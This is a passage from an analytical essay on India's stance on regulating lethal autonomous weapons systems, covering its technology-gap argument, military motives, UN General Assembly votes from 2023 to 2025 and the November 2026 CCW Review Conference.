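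Some of these states share India's suspicion of suppliers. Egypt and Cuba told the First Committee in November 2023 that the Arms Trade Treaty, under which exporters assess the risks of each arms sale, favours exporters. Egypt complained that vague criteria let exporters abuse the treaty's provisions, and Cuba said exporters could manipulate those provisions for political reasons. Yet Egypt backed that year's LAWS resolution. In its explanation of vote, it blamed slow progress on states seeking dominance and called for equitable rules. Indonesia, which had objected to the limits the Arms Trade Treaty placed on developing countries, also backed the resolution.

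The two positions are compatible, because an arms trade rule lets the seller judge the buyer, whereas a ban on a weapon binds both. If the weapons themselves widen the gap, as India itself seemed to fear in 2014, then a state with little prospect of building them gains from a ban. At the preparatory meeting, Maat for Peace, an Egyptian human rights group, asked for prohibitions and, to prevent a monopoly, for the transfer of AI technology to developing countries.

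India's best answer is that a state with no drone or chip industry gives up nothing by accepting controls, and so cannot speak for a state that is building one. This would explain Panama's position. It explains Brazil's position less well, because Brazil has a large aerospace company, and it hardly explains Pakistan's, because Pakistan makes armed drones.

India could also point to the cost of compliance. Realistic simulations, checks for bias and legal reviews need laboratories, data and specialists. A country that sells thousands of weapons can spread that expense over all of them, while a newcomer has only its first few, so the same rules would burden newcomers more. This is the most convincing version of the concern that controls would disadvantage latecomers, and India's complaint in 2023 about "the realities of capacity" comes close to it. But the usual remedy is technical assistance,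 which states can provide while still regulating development.

The positions of the major powers also weaken the nuclear comparison. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the NPT, which preserved their advantage. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express on the November review conference, says that the states with the technology, including the United States and Russia, are the ones reluctant to accept a treaty on LAWS. Russia told the First Committee in 2023 that it opposed a moratorium on LAWS "and the technologies used to create them". A leading military power can evidently defend dual-use technology in much the same terms as India does. If a treaty were likely to keep the leaders ahead, Russia and the United States ought to be more willing to support it.

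The most capable states could stay outside a binding instrument while weaker states joined it, which would widen the gap as India fears. Singapore made a related point in September 2026 when it said that such an instrument would hardly be effective without them. This is a sound reason to want the most capable states included, and to negotiate in the CCW, but it has no bearing on whether the rules should cover only the use of these weapons.

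### India's own weapons and its neighbours

A simpler explanation of India's position is that India wants these weapons. The Carnegie Endowment wrote in August 2024 that developing them was a crucial military priority for India. It listed possible uses along remote and mountainous borders, against militants crossing them, in places where an enemy has cut communications, and at sea. Its examples of existing systems are weaker evidence, because none would be a LAWS under India's definition. One dispenses countermeasures, and another helps to tow an artillery gun. The third, the MQ-9B SeaGuardian that India sent to a hijacked ship in the Arabian Sea, is an American drone with a remote crew. These systems show an interest in autonomy, and the SeaGuardian also shows that India still depends on foreign suppliers.

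Other dated evidence is stronger. In July 2022 India's defence ministry launched 75 AI products for military use, including robotic and uncrewed systems. In May 2025 Indian forces used loitering munitions against Pakistani radars and air defences in a four-day conflict. India's working paper is dated 16 May, six days after the fighting stopped, and its definition would exclude such munitions if an operator could stop them. The conflict cannot have produced this exclusion, because India had already proposed it in Geneva that March.

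India told the September 2026 meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". In 2023 it abstained on a resolution supporting the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, and praised the CCW's protocol on mines for considering the defence needs of states with long borders. India has long borders with China and Pakistan. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026) quotes Lex International, a philanthropic group that funds work on the issue, as naming India among the key opponents of negotiations, along with the United States, Russia and Israel. Lex International is not neutral, but India's request for more deliberation is consistent with its description.

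The military explanation accounts for details that concern about development does not. Exempting supervised loitering munitions from the rules, or softening limits on targets with the words "where appropriate and feasible", does not help hospitals or farms. But India was warning about the technology gap in 2014, well before most of this evidence, and by then suppliers had been refusing it both civilian and military goods for forty years. A government with that experience could want both secure access to technology for its laboratories and freedom for its armed forces, and both aims require much the same diplomacy.

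A treaty that limited only the use of autonomous weapons would leave China free to develop them, as China wanted in 2018. If India mainly feared falling behind China, it might be expected to want limits on development, enforced by inspections. But India may doubt that inspectors could find anything in software, or it may expect to do better in a race than under a treaty. Pakistan, which has to keep up with India, has chosen to support limits on development.

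## How India voted at the United Nations and the reasons it gave

India can block a text in Geneva by withholding its agreement, but in the UN General Assembly it has only one vote among 193. Austria and a group of other states have put a resolution on LAWS to the Assembly every autumn since 2023, so India has had to take a position on texts it could not stop. It voted against the first resolution, abstained on the second and supported the third.

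These resolutions are not binding. States vote on each one twice, first in the First Committee and some weeks later in the full Assembly. They can also ask for separate votes on individual paragraphs, either in the preamble, which sets out background and concerns, or in the operative part, which contains the requests and decisions. The totals below list votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

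| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | General Assembly | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023, draft L.56) | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Against |
| 79/62 (2024, draft L.77) | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained |
| 80/57 (2025, draft L.41) | Completion of the CCW group's "elements of an instrument", with a view to negotiations | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | In favour (committee vote) |

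### 2023: a vote against a modest request

The first resolution did little more than ask the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on LAWS, invite views from international organisations and civil society, and report to the Assembly a year later. Only Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia joined India in voting against it in committee on 1 November 2023. India voted against it again when the Assembly adopted it on 22 December.

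India was less hostile in the votes on separate paragraphs, according to the United Nations record of the committee meeting. Of the eleven paragraphs voted on separately, India opposed three, supported one and abstained on seven, including all four operative paragraphs. So it did not vote against the report itself or any other request in the resolution, whereas Belarus, Mali and Russia voted against two of the operative paragraphs.

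India voted against three paragraphs, all in the preamble. It was the only state to oppose the first, which affirmed that international law, including human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It was also alone in opposing the fourth, on the weapons' possible effects on global security and on regional and international stability. Belarus, Mali, North Korea and Russia joined India in opposing the sixth, which also concerned human rights. The paragraph India supported was about the serious challenges and concerns that new military technology raises, which suggests that India did not object to every expression of suspicion about technology.

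In its explanation of vote, India told the committee that the CCW was the appropriate forum because it balances military necessity against humanitarian concerns. The Geneva group still had to reach common understandings on definitions, and India thought it would not help to broaden the subject beyond "lethal" weapons or to add concepts that lacked consensus, "such as regional stability". It also thought parallel mandates would duplicate effort and resources.

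These reasons do not explain why India voted against the resolution instead of abstaining, and India did not explain the choice. Other states raised similar objections without voting against it. The United States and Australia also opposed a parallel process, but both voted in favour. China complained about the forum and the neglect of the word "lethal", and Israel made similar points, but both abstained.

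India's objection to "regional stability" was more distinctive and probably stems from its rivalry with Pakistan. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reports that India and Israel cast the only votes against a committee resolution on regional arms control in November 2026, while 180 states supported it. Pakistan and Belarus had proposed the resolution, and India cited cross-border security concerns. If other states judged Indian weapons by their effect on South Asia, they would be comparing India with Pakistan, but India also has to plan for China. India did not state this reasoning in 2023, so the connection is an inference.

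### 2024: the same reasons, a different vote

The second resolution did more of what India had objected to. It led to informal consultations in New York, which opened on 12 May 2025, with sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The consultations were a second venue for the subject, open to states outside the CCW and not bound by its consensus rule. Although India had voted against the first resolution, it abstained on the second, both in committee and in the Assembly on 2 December 2024.

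Much of India's explanation repeated the previous year's, in places word for word. The Permanent Mission of India again called the CCW the appropriate forum, complained of duplication and asked for common understandings on definitions. India had abstained on the seventh and ninth operative paragraphs because of the parallel processes. It had voted against the fourth preambular paragraph because of "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement".

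India also voted against the second preambular paragraph, this time explaining that the application of international human rights law and international criminal law falls outside the committee's subject matter. The objection was about which UN body should discuss these laws, and India did not claim that autonomous weapons are exempt from them. The same objection probably explains India's vote against the first paragraph in 2023. However, human rights are hard to keep out of the debate on autonomous weapons, since it came to the CCW from a human rights forum.

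The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) shows how other states' positions had changed. Mali and Niger, which had voted against the first resolution in committee, voted in favour. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine had supported the first resolution in committee but abstained on the second. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. India abstained, joining a more varied group that also included China, Israel and Türkiye. Pakistan and the United States voted in favour.

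India did not explain why it had softened its vote. It may have disliked being one of five states against a resolution that 164 supported. It may also have found a discussion in New York easier to tolerate because the CCW's expert group had new work under way in Geneva. Automated Decision Research reports that, at their 2023 meeting, the CCW's parties told the Group of Governmental Experts to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Both explanations are guesses, but they fit better than a change of view on the substance, since India kept almost all its objections.

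### 2025: support, with the treaty question left open

Austria introduced the third draft for itself and 21 other states, including Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. India was not among them. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) summarises the draft as a call on the CCW in Geneva to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. The committee adopted the draft on 6 November 2025.

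India voted in favour, and the Permanent Mission of India acknowledged "the efforts of the co-sponsors to accommodate our concerns". That is slightly cooler than saying that the sponsors had succeeded, and India did not list the changes it had in mind. A comparison of the texts and explanations suggests three:

- The earlier resolutions expressed concern about "regional and international stability". The corresponding passage in 2025 referred to "international peace and security", a standard phrase from the UN Charter that does not single out any region.
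- India no longer complained about duplication. The central request was now addressed to the CCW, the forum India prefers.
- India's objection to the paragraph on international law now covered only human rights law. The sponsors may have taken out criminal law, or India may have stopped pressing the point. It abstained on the paragraph instead of opposing it.

The change of wording on stability is the clearest of these, because India had objected to that phrase by name in 2023. The sponsors gave up little by making it, since the 2025 passage still warned of an arms race, of proliferation to non-state actors and of a lower threshold for conflict. India itself had feared in 2014 that states with such weapons would resort to force more readily, so it had no obvious reason to object to this part.

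India supported the resolution without committing itself to a treaty. In its explanation, it repeated the Geneva group's mandate almost word for word, including the phrases "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature". Austria, by contrast, told the committee that its priority was a legal framework with "clear red lines". Both governments could vote for the text because it left the form of the eventual instrument to the CCW. India's vote for a non-binding resolution is also consistent with Pradhan's description of the country as championing flexible, voluntary commitments.

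India was not following the United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions but against the third. India also reported no reservation about any operative paragraph, after abstaining on all four in 2023 and on two in 2024. Some of these paragraphs were contentious. The third operative paragraph passed in committee by 135–5–13, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

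The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025. The library record, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), gives vote totals but no roll call, so the firm evidence for India's support is its explanation of the committee vote. India probably voted the same way in the Assembly, as it had on the two earlier resolutions. Between the committee and the Assembly, votes against rose only from five to six, and abstentions fell from eight to seven.

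A fourth resolution followed in the autumn of 2026. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour in committee, up from 156 the year before. That total does not show how India voted or why.

### What the votes say about the technology gap

India did not mention the technology gap, the stigmatisation of dual-use technology or access for peaceful purposes in any of its explanations from 2023, 2024 and 2025, although it had raised the technology gap in the same committee in 2014. At the 2023 meeting, Türkiye explained its abstention partly by saying that the relevant technologies, such as AI, sensors, robotics and computer vision, would probably be dual-use. It warned that states' efforts should not hamper access to civilian research and its uses. India spoke later in the same meeting but did not take up the point.

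India's explanations of vote left out the technology gap, but its diplomats kept raising it in Geneva between the votes in New York. Explanations of vote are short and respond to a particular text. These resolutions asked for a report, consultations and faster work in the CCW, and did not restrict the sale of sensors or chips. India most likely omitted the argument because it saw no immediate threat to its access to technology.

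India gave other reasons for voting against the 2023 resolution, so that vote is not evidence that it was defending developing countries' access to technology. Nor does its support in 2025 show that it had stopped worrying about access. A vote on a text that limited transfers of components, or called on states to control dual-use goods, would be a much better test, but the Assembly has not held one.

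The votes are better evidence of India's preference for the CCW, the one point it made in all three years. India was more selective in complaining about duplication. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in the military domain, which set up informal exchanges in Geneva outside the CCW. India is not among the five states against or the five abstaining listed in the United Nations press release. India co-sponsored the exchanges held in June 2026, according to NDTV, and its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, called for human judgement and oversight "throughout the AI lifecycle". India evidently accepts some discussion of military AI outside the CCW. It is more insistent on keeping the talks on LAWS, which could lead to a treaty, in the CCW, where it can block a text.

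The choice of forum may also affect the technology gap, although India did not make this connection in these explanations. The guiding principle on peaceful uses applies only within the CCW. If states negotiated a treaty through the General Assembly, the principle would not automatically apply, and a majority could adopt terms that India disliked. India could refuse to join, but the countries that supply its technology might join. Keeping the talks in the CCW therefore protects India's access to technology as well as its military freedom. The votes cannot show which matters more to India.

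### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference gave India much of what it had asked for. On 21 November 2026 the parties agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, aiming for rules by 2028. They could build on a text that nearly 130 countries had agreed in September, by Geo News's count. They did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding, so it could be anything from a new protocol to a political declaration.

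The New Indian Express reported that a majority of states favoured a binding agreement. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. India is not among its examples, but this is weak evidence that India wanted anything stronger, since in September it had asked for more time to deliberate.

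Because the parties act by consensus, India must at least have chosen not to block the new mandate. It had little reason to block it, since the talks stay in the CCW and the instrument's legal form remains open, as it was under the mandate India quoted approvingly in 2025. It is less clear that India supported the target date.

The drafting will also be a more direct test of India's technology argument than the votes in New York were, because states will have to decide whether the instrument covers development and transfer as well as use, and whether it protects civilian trade. The draft of December 2025 had no clause on peaceful uses, and India now has two years to ask for one.
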